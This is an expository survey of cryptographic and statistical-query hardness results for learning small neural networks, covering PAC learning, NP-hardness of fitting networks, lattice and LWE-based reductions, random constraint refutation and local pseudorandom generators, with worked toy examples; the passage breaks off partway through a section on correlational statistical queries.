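# Cryptographic and statistical-query hardness of learning neural networks

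## What does it mean for a class of neural networks to be hard to learn?

Computational learning theory studies which functions an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. When the function is a neural network, the algorithm receives inputs together with the unknown network's outputs, and has to produce a predictor that agrees with the network on new inputs. For several classes of very small networks, no algorithm can do this in a reasonable amount of time, provided that certain problems underlying modern cryptography are as difficult as cryptographers think. Other results need no such assumption, but they apply only to algorithms whose access to the data is through averages, as is roughly true of gradient descent. Both kinds of result seem to conflict with the fact that people train far larger networks every day, and explaining how they are compatible requires looking closely at what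 the theorems assume.

### Networks, examples and learners

A unit in a neural network takes a vector x of n numbers, forms a weighted sum w·x + b, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. It therefore computes a *halfspace*, a function that tells on which side of a hyperplane the input lies. A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) outputs max(0, w·x + b). A network with one hidden layer feeds the same input to k units and combines their outputs:

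f(x) = λ₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + λₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

A second hidden layer would take the outputs of the first as its inputs. In this report, depth means the number of hidden layers. Some papers also count the output layer, so they call a network with one hidden layer "depth 2".

All functions of this form, for a given n and k, make up a *concept class*, the set from which the unknown target f comes. The standard definition of learning such a class is *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *learning*, which goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the four decades of work since. The learner receives pairs (x, f(x)), where each x is drawn independently from some distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis h that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of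 fresh inputs from the same distribution. When outputs are real numbers, the error is instead the average of (f(x) − h(x))². A learner is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the network.

Some classes have very simple learners. When the target is an AND of some of the n input bits and their negations, the learner can start with the AND of all n bits and their n negations, then delete every bit or negation that is false in an example with label 1. After a number of examples proportional to (n + log(1/δ))/ε, the remaining AND has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

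Definitions of learning for neural networks differ in what the learner may output. A *proper* learner must output a member of the concept class, so a learner for networks with ten hidden units must return a network with ten hidden units. An *improper* learner may output any predictor that can be evaluated efficiently. Without the efficiency requirement, the definition would not limit computation, since a learner could return its raw data with an instruction to run an exponential search for each prediction.

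*Weak learning* requires only that the hypothesis beat the best constant guess by a margin that shrinks at most polynomially in n. For balanced yes/no labels, the hypothesis must be right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/nᶜ for some constant c.

Another choice is which input distributions the learner must handle. *Distribution-free* learning requires success on every input distribution, whereas *distribution-specific* learning requires it only on a particular one, such as the Gaussian or uniformly random bits. In the distribution-free setting, a technique called boosting turns any weak learner into an accurate one by running it repeatedly on reweighted data, so if accurate learning is hard, weak learning is too. Daniely and Vardi (2021) point out in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that this argument fails for a fixed distribution, because reweighting the data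 changes the distribution and the learner's guarantee no longer applies. A proof that accurate learning is hard on Gaussian inputs therefore does not show that weak learning is hard on them.

Finally, definitions differ in what they assume about the labels. In the *noise-free* or *realizable* setting, every label is exactly f(x). With random noise, some labels may be wrong. In *agnostic* learning, there may be no member of the class that fits the data, and the learner has to do about as well as the best member.

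These choices determine the strength of a hardness theorem, which is stronger when the learning task it rules out is easier. If a theorem shows only that no proper learner can handle every distribution with noisy labels, learning may still be possible with an improper learner, a specific input distribution or noise-free labels. Very few such possibilities would remain if a theorem ruled out even weak, improper learning from noise-free labels on Gaussian inputs.

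### Number of examples and running time

One might expect networks to be hard to learn because they are so flexible that no reasonable amount of data pins them down. This is false for networks of polynomial size, and the argument is short. Take a finite class H and an algorithm that returns any member of H that fits all m examples. A member with error above ε fits a single random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Adding this up over the whole class, the chance that any bad member survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). That is no more than δ once

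m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of examples that suffice for learning depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^32,000 settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22,000, so some 2.2 million examples suffice for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. Rounding the weights simplifies the calculation but isn't essential. For threshold networks with unrounded weights, *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) cites the known result that the VC dimension, which governs the necessary number of examples, grows linearly with the number of connections, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also cites the result that a threshold network with about T layers and T² units can compute any function that a computer program evaluates in T steps.

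So the class is rich, and it requires few examples. But the calculation doesn't include the computation needed to find a network in the class that fits those examples. Trying all 2^32,000 settings is infeasible, and the central question is whether a faster procedure always exists.

### Fitting a network of three units

The first hardness results were about this search. In 1987, J. Stephen Judd showed that deciding whether a given network has weights that fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even if the network only has to get two thirds of them right. (Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, and a fast algorithm for finding them would give fast algorithms for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.) But his networks had irregular wiring and a number of hidden units that grew with the input.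 A year later, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest showed that the problem is NP-complete even for about the smallest network with a hidden layer, which has n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units, and one threshold output unit.

Blum and Rivest's proof starts from set splitting, the problem of deciding whether a set S can be divided into two parts so that no subset on a given list lies wholly inside either part. They turn each instance of this problem into a set of training examples. The all-zeros input gets a positive label. Each element of S gives a negative example with a single 1 in that element's position, and each subset on the list gives a positive example with 1s in the positions of its members.

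For example, if S = {1, 2, 3} and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative examples are 100, 010 and 001, and the positive ones are 000, 110 and 011. Dividing S into {1, 3} and {2} solves the splitting problem and gives the two hidden units. The first unit fires when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −1/2, and the second fires when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −1/2. Of the six examples, the first inequality fails only on 100 and 001, and the second fails only on 010, so the AND of the two units classifies all six correctly.

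The converse also holds. Suppose two hyperplanes confine the positive examples to one region. Each negative example must lie beyond at least one of them, which assigns every element of S to a part. If all the elements of some listed subset lay beyond the same hyperplane, the sum of those points would too. But that sum is a positive example, so this cannot happen. Six further points in three extra dimensions force the output unit to compute an AND. A fast algorithm for deciding whether the three units can fit the data would therefore give a fast algorithm for set splitting. For ReLU networks the fitting problem is, if anything, harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof that it is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

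The theorem covers only a learner that must return a network of the same form, so it does not show that small networks are hard to learn in general. Blum and Rivest gave an example that becomes easy when the learner can return something else. If the output unit computes an exclusive-or of the two hidden units, fitting the network is again NP-complete (for inputs with three possible values). But the exclusive-or depends only on the sign of the product (w₁·x + b₁)(w₂·x + b₂), which expands into a weighted sum of inputs and products of pairs of inputs. A single threshold unit that receives those products as extra inputs can fit the same data, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 original inputs, the enlarged unit has about 5,000 inputs.

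Servedio describes the same effect for logical formulas that are ORs of three ANDs. Finding such a formula that fits the data is as hard as colouring a graph with three colours. But by the distributive law, each of these formulas can also be written as an AND of many three-part ORs, and the deletion procedure above can learn formulas in that form efficiently.

Modern practice is also improper in this sense. Livni and colleagues observe that networks larger than necessary are easier to train. In the extreme case, where the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, one can usually fit the examples by setting the hidden weights at random and training only the output weights, which is an easy convex problem. The resulting network will overfit, so this is not a learning algorithm, but it shows that fitting the data is no longer the main difficulty once the learner may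 choose its own architecture.

The original three-unit network may still be hard to learn. When its output is an AND, the target is an intersection of two halfspaces, and Daniely and Vardi reported in 2021 that no efficient distribution-free algorithm was known even for that, proper or improper. But NP-completeness does not settle the question, because a reduction like Blum and Rivest's encodes a hard problem as the question of whether a small fitting network exists, and an improper learner can predict well without answering that question. Daniely and Vardi think it unlikely that anyone will derive hardness of improper learning from standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP without a dramatic breakthrough in complexity theory.

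### Conditional proofs and the pseudorandom-function argument

Hardness results for improper learning are *conditional*. The proof uses a hypothetical efficient learner as a subroutine in an efficient algorithm for another problem, which researchers believe has no efficient algorithm. If they are right, the learner cannot exist. Some assumption is unavoidable at present. As Servedio explains, if P equalled NP, a small circuit that fits the data could be found in polynomial time, and by the counting argument above it would predict well. An unconditional proof that polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. Unconditional results do exist for restricted families of algorithms, the main one being algorithms that make only statistical queries.

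A conditional theorem establishes hardness only if its assumption is true, and assumptions are sometimes refuted. Servedio recounts that in 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived the hardness of several basic classes from a new conjecture about random constraint problems, which Allen and colleagues soon refuted with an efficient algorithm. Some of these hardness results have since been proved from other assumptions. For instance, Daniely and Vardi used a different, better-tested assumption to show that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn for any number of halfspaces that grows with n.

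The simplest conditional proof uses *pseudorandom functions*, which Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, trace to 1984 work by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. A pseudorandom function family contains one function f_s for each secret key s of n bits. Anyone with the key can compute f_s quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell f_s from a truly random function, even if it can query the function at inputs of its choice. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build such a family from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. The existence of one-way functions is about the mildest assumption in cryptography.

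Now suppose that some efficient algorithm learns the family, with one output bit per function. Someone presents a box that contains either f_s for a random key s or a truly random function, and the task is to find out which. The test goes like this:

1. Ask the box for its values at random inputs and hand the results to the learner as training examples.
2. Take the hypothesis h that the learner returns, and compare it with the box on fresh random inputs.
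3. Answer "pseudorandom" if h does noticeably better than chance.

If the box holds f_s, then h predicts well, by the definition of learning. If the box holds a random function, its value at a new input is a random bit independent of the training data, so h is right half the time. With inputs of 128 bits and a million training examples, the chance that a fresh input has already occurred is about 3 in 10³³. The test works even if the learner is only slightly better than guessing. At 55% accuracy, h gets about 5,500 of 10,000 fresh inputs right, while guessing gets about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. An advantage of 1/nᶜ requires more test inputs, but still only polynomially many. The learner would therefore break the pseudorandom function, so if one-way functions exist, no such learner does.

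This argument shows that even improper learning is hard, because the hypothesis h can be any efficient program. It also holds when the labels have no noise, the inputs are uniform, the learner only has to learn weakly, and the learner can choose its own inputs. According to Servedio, Valiant noted the connection in his 1984 paper. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant state that if a one-way function exists, then for some polynomial p, no polynomial-time algorithm learns circuits with at most p(n) gates. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the version for weak, improper learning under the uniform distribution.

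ReLU networks can simulate Boolean circuits. On bits, a single ReLU computes AND as max(0, x + y − 1), and another computes negation as max(0, 1 − x). A polynomial-size circuit can therefore be converted into a polynomial-size ReLU network with roughly as many hidden layers as the circuit has levels. An efficient learner for all such networks would have to learn the ones that compute pseudorandom functions.

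The same example shows that a class can be learnable from little data but still require too much computation. With 128-bit keys the family has 2¹²⁸ members, so by the formula for m, about 9,300 examples are enough to determine the function to within 1% error, but no efficient algorithm can recover it from them.

### What "hard" covers

In Daniely and Vardi's definition, an algorithm learns a class if it succeeds for every target in the class. A class is therefore hard if every efficient algorithm fails on some member, which may differ from one algorithm to the next. No single function is hard to learn in this sense, because for any fixed f there is an algorithm that outputs f without using its data. The class of all polynomial-size networks is hard, even though it contains constants, single ReLUs and simple ANDs, which are each easy to learn.

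The pseudorandom-function argument shows that every efficient learner fails on nearly all of the family, not just on one target, because an efficient learner that succeeded for a noticeable fraction of keys could distinguish the family from random functions. But the family is a special subset of the class, with weights designed to hide a key. If a class is hard to learn, any larger class is too, but a smaller one may be easy. Theorems of this kind therefore don't rule out that the networks resembling whatever generates photographs or sentences form an easy subclass.

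The networks in this argument have enough layers to run a cipher, so it is not surprising that they are hard to learn. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes the usual proof, which shows that a class can express some cryptographically hard function, and adds that learning theory aims to determine whether *natural* classes can be learned. Over the past three decades, researchers have mostly tried to fit the hard function into smaller networks. Servedio credits Naor and Reingold with constructing pseudorandom functions in circuits of majority gates only five levels deep, assuming that factoring is hard. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves hardness for two hidden layers of ReLUs with Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels, under an assumption related to lattices. *Information Loss Is All You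 Need* (2026) also proves hardness for two hidden layers, with inputs uniform on a finite grid, based on the hardness of worst-case lattice problems.

In 2022, Chen and colleagues listed as open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for learning sums of ReLUs with positive output weights, a special case of networks with one hidden layer. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) reports one. Researchers are still trying to determine how small and shallow a network can be, and how ordinary its inputs, and still be hard to learn.

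## How does a secure cryptosystem become a learning problem that no efficient algorithm solves?

The pseudorandom-function argument applies only to networks with enough layers to run a cipher. Public-key cryptography gives hard classes of much smaller networks. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but decrypting it takes the matching private key. Whoever prepares the training data can therefore do the encryption, and the network only has to compute the decryption. If decryption is simple, a small network can do this even when encryption takes much more computation.

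### Kearns and Valiant's argument

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant worked out this idea in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. Servedio credits their paper with the first hardness results for improper learning.

Suppose a cryptosystem encrypts single bits, with fresh randomness each time, so that each bit has many possible ciphertexts. Suppose also that an efficient algorithm learns some class containing the decryption function of every private key. An eavesdropper who has only the public key can then read messages as follows:

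1. Choose many random bits and encrypt each of them with the public key.
2. Give the learner the pairs (ciphertext, bit) as training examples.
3. Apply the resulting hypothesis h to an intercepted ciphertext.

The intercepted ciphertext comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so h decrypts it correctly with probability close to 1. The eavesdropper never uses the private key. The key's only role is to define a decryption function that fits all the examples, which guarantees that the target belongs to the class. Even an advantage of 1/nᶜ over guessing would break the cryptosystem, since the usual definition of security requires that no efficient attacker guess an encrypted bit noticeably better than a coin flip. So if the cryptosystem is secure, even weak learning of the class is hard.

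Unlike the pseudorandom-function argument, this one does not cover learners that choose their own inputs. Such a learner could ask for the label of an arbitrary string, which the eavesdropper cannot decrypt.

Kearns and Valiant showed that if breaking the RSA cryptosystem, factoring certain products of two primes, or recognising squares modulo such a product is hard, then so is learning Boolean formulas, finite automata, and constant-depth threshold circuits, which are neural networks made of threshold units with a fixed number of layers. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) summarise these results in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*.

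A network with a fixed number of layers can decrypt RSA if its inputs include some precomputed values. Decryption raises the ciphertext x to a large secret power modulo a public number N. The repeated squares x, x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on, modulo N, don't depend on the secret, so the eavesdropper can compute them and append them to each input. If the secret exponent is 13, the network only has to multiply x, x⁴ and x⁸ modulo N. Later proofs also move public computation into the inputs, and with a simpler decryption function they need only one hidden layer.

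### Learning with errors

The simpler decryption functions come from lattice cryptography, and the easiest example uses the *learning with errors* problem (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. LWE has a modulus q and a secret vector s of n integers modulo q. Each sample consists of a uniformly random vector a and the number b = a·s + e modulo q, where e is a small random error. The problem is to distinguish these samples from pairs in which b is also uniformly random.

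For a toy instance, take q = 17, n = 2 and the secret s = (3, 5).

| a | a·s mod 17 | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| (11, 4) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (6, 13) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| (9, 1) | 15 | +1 | 16 |

The owner of the secret publishes the a's and b's as the public key. Elimination would find the secret from the first two equations if they were exact, but the errors make it return (9, 1), which is wrong in both coordinates. An attacker could try all 289 possible secrets in this example, but real systems use hundreds of coordinates, so there are too many secrets to try. Elimination also fails at that size, because each step multiplies the errors along with the equations, and the errors soon spread over the whole range from 0 to q − 1.

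To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random subset of the published equations and, if the bit is 1, also adds 8 (half of 17, rounded down) to the right-hand side. Encrypting a 1 with the first and third equations gives a = (8, 3) and b = 8 + 15 + 8, which is 14 modulo 17, so the ciphertext is (8, 3, 14). Encrypting a 0 with the first, second and fourth equations gives (5, 12, 8).

Decryption computes b − a·s modulo 17, which leaves the sum of the errors, plus 8 if the bit was 1. For the first ciphertext, the result is 14 − 39 = −25, which is 9 modulo 17. This is near 8, so the bit is 1. For the second, it is 8 − 75 = −67, which is 1 modulo 17, so the bit is 0. Results from 5 to 12 mean 1, and all others mean 0.

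A real system publishes many more equations. If they were truly random, the sum of a random subset would be almost uniform, and the ciphertext would reveal almost nothing about the bit. So an eavesdropper who could read encrypted bits could also tell LWE samples from random ones.

### Decryption as an intersection of halfspaces

In 2009, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed that a network with one hidden layer can do this kind of decryption. The toy system is small enough that we can write out the network.

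Modulo 17, subtracting 3 times a number is the same as adding 14 times that number, so decryption computes b + 14a₁ + 12a₂ modulo 17. Write the three numbers of the ciphertext in binary, with five bits each. The result is then a weighted sum of 15 bits. The bit worth 2 in a₁ has weight 28, but because only the remainder modulo 17 matters, 11 will do just as well. After reducing every weight in this way, the weighted sum L lies between 0 and 123. The decrypted bit is 0 if L is within 4 of a multiple of 17, and 1 otherwise. Only the multiples 0, 17, …, 119 are close enough to matter, so the bit is 1 exactly when

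(L − 17j)² > 16 for every j = 0, 1, …, 7.

The ciphertext (8, 3, 14) gives L = 43, which is more than 4 away from both 34 and 51, so all eight conditions hold. The ciphertext (5, 12, 8) gives L = 52, and the condition for 51 fails.

Each condition is quadratic in the 15 bits. If the eavesdropper appends the 105 products of pairs of bits to the input, each condition becomes linear, so it defines a halfspace in 120 dimensions. The decryption function is the intersection of these eight halfspaces. As a network, it has eight hidden threshold units and an output unit that fires when all eight do. Two ReLUs can replace each hidden unit, because for integer t, max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t) is 1 when t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

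For larger parameters, the number of conditions is at most one more than the number of bits in the ciphertext, so a polynomial number of halfspaces is enough. Padding then turns this into n^ε halfspaces for any constant ε > 0. For example, if decryption takes N halfspaces on N inputs, appending irrelevant inputs until there are N¹⁰ makes the number of halfspaces equal to the number of inputs to the power 0.1. A learner that runs in time polynomial in N¹⁰ still runs in time polynomial in N. The small exponent therefore doesn't strengthen the theorem, and it doesn't mean that a few halfspaces are enough at any realistic size.

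Klivans and Sherstov applied this method to two of Regev's cryptosystems, both based on *lattices*. A lattice in n dimensions consists of all sums of integer multiples of n independent vectors, and finding its shortest nonzero vector seems to be hard when n is large.

*New Lattice Based Cryptographic Constructions* (Regev, 2004) provides one of the cryptosystems. Its security depends on the *unique shortest vector problem*, which is to find the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, given that it is shorter by a known factor than every lattice vector that isn't a multiple of it. A larger factor makes the problem easier, so a cryptosystem is safer if it relies on a smaller one. Regev reduced the factor from about n⁷ to about n^1.5. The ciphertext is one long integer, and the encrypted bit depends on whether dividing that integer by a secret number gives something close to a whole number, so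 the interval calculation works as before. The resulting theorem is that a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of n^ε halfspaces would give a polynomial-time algorithm for the unique shortest vector problem with factor n^1.5, up to logarithmic terms.

The other cryptosystem uses LWE with a modulus that is polynomial in n, so the halfspaces have small weights. A learner for these halfspaces would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for approximating shortest vectors, and shortest sets of independent vectors, within a factor of about n^1.5. The algorithm is quantum because Regev's proof that LWE is at least as hard as these lattice problems uses a quantum reduction. *Public-Key Cryptosystems from the Worst-Case Shortest Vector Problem* (Peikert, 2009) later gave a classical reduction for variants of the shortest vector problem.

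These are *worst-case* assumptions. The learner would fail even if only some lattices were hard, whereas RSA is secure only if typical keys are hard to break. *Improved Hardness of Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) notes that a large branch of cryptography depends on the same lattice problems, so many people have reason to look for algorithms that solve them. It also mentions that Klivans and Sherstov strengthened the hardness result from n^ε halfspaces to (log n)^C for some constant C > 2.

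That is still far from the cases algorithms can handle. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) describes the case of two halfspaces as still open.

### Random constraint formulas

Attempts to close this gap led to a kind of proof that uses no cryptosystem. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, start from a fixed sample of labelled examples. Either some member of the class fits the sample, or the labels were assigned uniformly at random. They show that if no efficient algorithm can tell these cases apart, no efficient algorithm can learn the class.

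The proof runs the learner on examples from the sample and checks how well its hypothesis fits the whole sample. If some function in the class fits the sample, the hypothesis will have small error. If the labels are coin flips, even an improper learner is very unlikely to return a hypothesis that fits, by a counting argument. A learner that uses M bits in total, including the examples it reads and its random choices, can return at most 2ᴹ different hypotheses. Each one gets at least three quarters of m random labels right with probability at most 2^(−m/8). With m = 8(M + n) examples, the chance that any of them fits this well is at most 2⁻ⁿ.

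The sample must therefore be too large for the learner to memorise. An efficient learner may use any polynomial number of examples, so the two cases must be hard to tell apart for samples of size nᵈ, for every d, which turned out to be difficult to achieve.

Candidates for such samples come from constraint problems. In K-SAT, each constraint is an OR of K variables or their negations, such as "x₁ or not x₅ or x₉", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the constraints. Random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and more than about 5.2n constraints have fewer than one satisfying assignment on average, so with somewhat more constraints they are almost always unsatisfiable. An algorithm *refutes* random formulas if it recognises almost all of them as unsatisfiable and never calls a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

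Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz turned this into a learning problem by treating each constraint as an input and the assignment as the unknown function, which labels a constraint 1 if the assignment satisfies it. A formula is satisfiable exactly when one of these functions labels all its constraints 1. But the constant function 1 also does this, which makes the learning problem trivial. To avoid that problem, they used more complicated kinds of constraint and assumed that a broad family of them is hard to refute even with nᵈ constraints. From this assumption they derived that intersections of any growing number of halfspaces are hard to learn.

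*How to refute a random CSP* (Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, 2015) disproved this assumption with an efficient algorithm. The algorithm refutes random formulas with about n^(t/2) constraints if no probability distribution over the true/false patterns that satisfy a constraint on k variables makes every t positions look like independent coin flips. With that many constraints, it can certify that under *every* assignment the values at any t positions are close to uniform. An assignment that satisfied all the constraints would therefore produce such a distribution, which doesn't exist. For the constraints that Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz had used, the condition holds at t = 4, so about n² constraints are enough, however many variables each constraint contains.

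Ordinary K-SAT resists this attack. Every pattern with an odd number of true entries satisfies an OR, and in a random pattern of this kind, any K − 1 entries are independent coin flips. The algorithm therefore needs about n^(K/2) constraints, more than nᵈ once K is large enough.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz rebuilt the argument on K-SAT alone. They group the constraints into blocks of r constraints that share no variables, and count a block as true if all its constraints are. To get examples with both labels, they toss a coin for each block and either keep it with label 1 or replace it with a fresh random block labelled 0. If the original formula was satisfiable, its satisfying assignment makes every kept block true, so it fits the new labels if it also makes every replacement block false. The assignment makes a random block true with probability (1 − 2⁻ᴷ)ʳ. For K = 3 and a million blocks,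 r = 207 brings the chance of even one mismatch below one in a million. In general, r has to grow faster than log n.

A block is false when at least one of its r constraints fails, and a constraint fails when all K of its entries are false. The function that indicates whether a block is false is therefore an OR of r ANDs, which is called a *DNF formula* with r terms, and its negation is an intersection of r halfspaces. So if for every d there is some K such that random K-SAT with nᵈ constraints is hard to refute, then DNF formulas and intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn when the number of terms or halfspaces grows faster than log n. The corresponding networks have one hidden layer, with one unit per term or halfspace.

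Allen and colleagues considered this assumption plausible, even with K not much larger than 2d. Logicians had proved that *resolution*, the form of reasoning used by many practical solvers, needs exponentially long refutations for random formulas with fewer than n^(K/2 − ε) constraints, and similar bounds hold for a powerful family of convex-optimisation methods. These results rule out particular methods of refutation but not every efficient algorithm. Research on refutation continues, and *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) extends the limited-independence approach to random constraints whose variables are not randomly negated.

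### Local pseudorandom generators

Daniely and Vardi reduced the number of units further by starting from a problem whose labels already look like random bits. A *local pseudorandom generator* stretches a random seed of n bits into a longer string in which each bit depends on only a constant number k of the seed's bits. In Oded Goldreich's 2000 construction, each output bit has its own random list of k positions in the seed, and the generator applies the same fixed function P to the bits at those positions. The lists are public and the seed is secret.

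The main assumption is that for every s > 1, there are some k and P for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish nˢ output bits from random bits with an advantage above 1/3. Cryptographers usually make the much stronger demand that the advantage be negligible. Each list of positions becomes an input, and its output bit becomes the label. A learner that could predict the labels of new lists could therefore distinguish the output from random bits.

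To see how small the network can be, suppose the seed is 0110 and P is the exclusive-or of two bits. For the list (3, 1), the output is the exclusive-or of the seed's third and first bits, which is 1. Daniely and Vardi encode each position in a list as a slice of n bits, with a 0 at that position and 1s elsewhere, so this list becomes 1101 followed by 0111. The seed has 0s at positions 1 and 4, so a slice points to a 1 in the seed exactly when its bits 1 and 4 are both 1. One AND can check this, and an AND of bits 2 and 3 can check that a slice points to a 0.

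Each combination of k seed bits that makes P output 1 needs one such AND, so a DNF formula with at most 2ᵏ terms computes all the labels. At most one of these ANDs can be true at a time, and a single ReLU computes each of them, so the label is the sum of at most 2ᵏ ReLUs. Because k is constant, any number of hidden units that grows with n, however slowly, eventually exceeds 2ᵏ. Under the assumption, therefore, no efficient algorithm can learn one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with a growing number of units for every distribution of inputs in {0, 1}ⁿ. The same is true of intersections of a growing number of halfspaces.

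The constants in this argument can be enormous. Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett proposed a specific *P*, which outputs the exclusive-or of *a* bits and the majority vote of *b* others. They conjecture that it is secure for *n*ˢ output bits if *a* ≥ 5*s* and *b* > 36*s*. For *s* = 2, each output bit then depends on at least 83 seed bits. With 83, half of the 2⁸³ combinations of their values would need a term.

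For this P, a different encoding is far more economical. Let J be the number of 1s among the exclusive-or bits and T the number among the majority bits. If the input marks the positions in the list with 1s, both are weighted sums of its bits. The label is 1 when T is above b/2 for even J, or below b/2 for odd J. For each value j from 0 to a, one quadratic condition can enforce this when J = j and hold automatically otherwise:

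b(J − j)² ± (T − b/2) > 0,

with a plus sign for even j and a minus sign for odd j. After appending products of pairs of bits, as before, about a halfspaces are enough, no matter how many bits take part in the majority vote.

This gives a lower bound even when the number of units stays constant. If the conjecture is true, learning an intersection of k halfspaces takes time at least of order n^(k/11), and learning a one-hidden-layer network of k ReLUs takes time at least of order n^(k/21). The bound is n¹⁰ for 210 ReLUs but only n for 21, which is about the time needed to read a single example, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the smallest networks.

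Researchers have studied local generators for two decades. Applebaum proved that the main assumption follows from a seemingly weaker one, that some functions of this form are hard to invert. The function he and Lovett proposed withstands linear and algebraic attacks, two broad classes that, according to Daniely and Vardi, include all known attacks on such generators. But it has no worst-case guarantee like the one for lattices, because no one has shown that an algorithm that breaks the generator would also solve the hardest instances of some older problem.

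### The objection that the inputs are artificial

All of these proofs keep the network small by putting part of the computation into the inputs, as repeated squares, products of bits, or slices that encode positions. Nobody trains networks on such data, and Daniely and colleagues describe the learning problems that come directly from cryptography as "usually artificial". They also point out that proving a learning problem hard requires less than building a cryptosystem. A cryptographer must find one distribution of instances that defeats every attacker, while someone proving that a class is hard in the distribution-free sense may choose inputs on which a given learning algorithm fails.

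Without the key, LWE ciphertexts look like uniformly random numbers, and no efficient algorithm can find anything that two encryptions of 1 have in common. Photographs of cats, by contrast, share fur, ears and outlines, which a learner can pick up. If a class is hard to learn only because of inputs like ciphertexts, that doesn't suggest it is hard to learn from photographs.

Daniely and Vardi partly answer the objection by proving hardness for some simple, fixed distributions. In one theorem, the input bits are independent and each is 1 with the same probability, which is not 1/2. In the proof, they draw random inputs and replace any that encodes a list with a list from the generator, along with that list's label. All other inputs get the label 1. The network now has to recognise inputs that aren't encodings, for example by checking every pair of positions in a slice for two 0s, so the number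 of hidden units rises to n^ε.

But the hard inputs are rare, so although the theorem rules out learning to arbitrarily high accuracy, a predictor that always answers 1 already has very small error in this construction. If each bit is 0 with probability 1/n, a slice contains exactly one 0 with probability about 1/e, and all k slices do with probability about e⁻ᵏ. For k = 10, that is about one input in 22,000, and the predictor is wrong on at most that fraction of inputs.

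Daniely and Vardi's hardness result requires two hidden layers for both uniformly random bits and Gaussian inputs. Later work based on a continuous version of LWE requires only one for Gaussian inputs. Changing the inputs doesn't make the target networks more natural, because their weights still encode a random seed or a private key.

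## Why can statistical queries, and gradients among them, not find a hidden parity?

The hardness proofs for improper learning described so far rest on unproven assumptions. Proofs about algorithms that learn only from averages over the data do not need such assumptions. The standard hard target for these algorithms is a *parity*, a function that indicates whether an odd number of bits in a hidden subset are 1.

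### Learning from averages

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Michael Kearns, 1998) studies which learning algorithms can tolerate errors in the labels. It replaces the learner's examples with approximate averages. In a *statistical query* (SQ), the learner chooses a *tolerance* τ and a function q(x, y) of an input x and its label y = f(x), with values between −1 and 1. The answer can be any number within τ of the average of q(x, f(x)) over the input distribution. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, each quick to evaluate, with 1/τ at most polynomial.

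The condition on τ is needed because a learner with real data has to estimate these averages. The average of q over m examples has a standard deviation of at most 1/√m, so a tolerance of τ takes about 1/τ² examples, or about a million for τ = 0.001.

The deletion procedure for learning an AND relies on individual examples, so a single wrong label can make it delete a bit that belongs to the target. An SQ version uses a query to estimate how often each bit is 0 while the label is 1, and deletes the bit only if this happens noticeably often.

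Random errors in the labels distort such averages predictably. If the labels are +1 and −1 and each is wrong with probability η, the average of y·g(x) is multiplied by 1 − 2η, for any function g. With 10% of labels wrong, the learner corrects its estimate by dividing it by 0.8. Kearns used this to show that every class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also learnable from noisy labels. He found SQ algorithms for practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable, with the notable exception of parities.

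### Gradients as correlational queries

When labels are +1 or −1, every query splits into two parts:

q(x, y) = [q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)]/2 + y·[q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]/2

The first part doesn't involve the label, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute its average without a query. The second part is the label y times a function g(x) of the input. Its average is the correlation of the target with g, and a query for this average is a *correlational statistical query* (CSQ).

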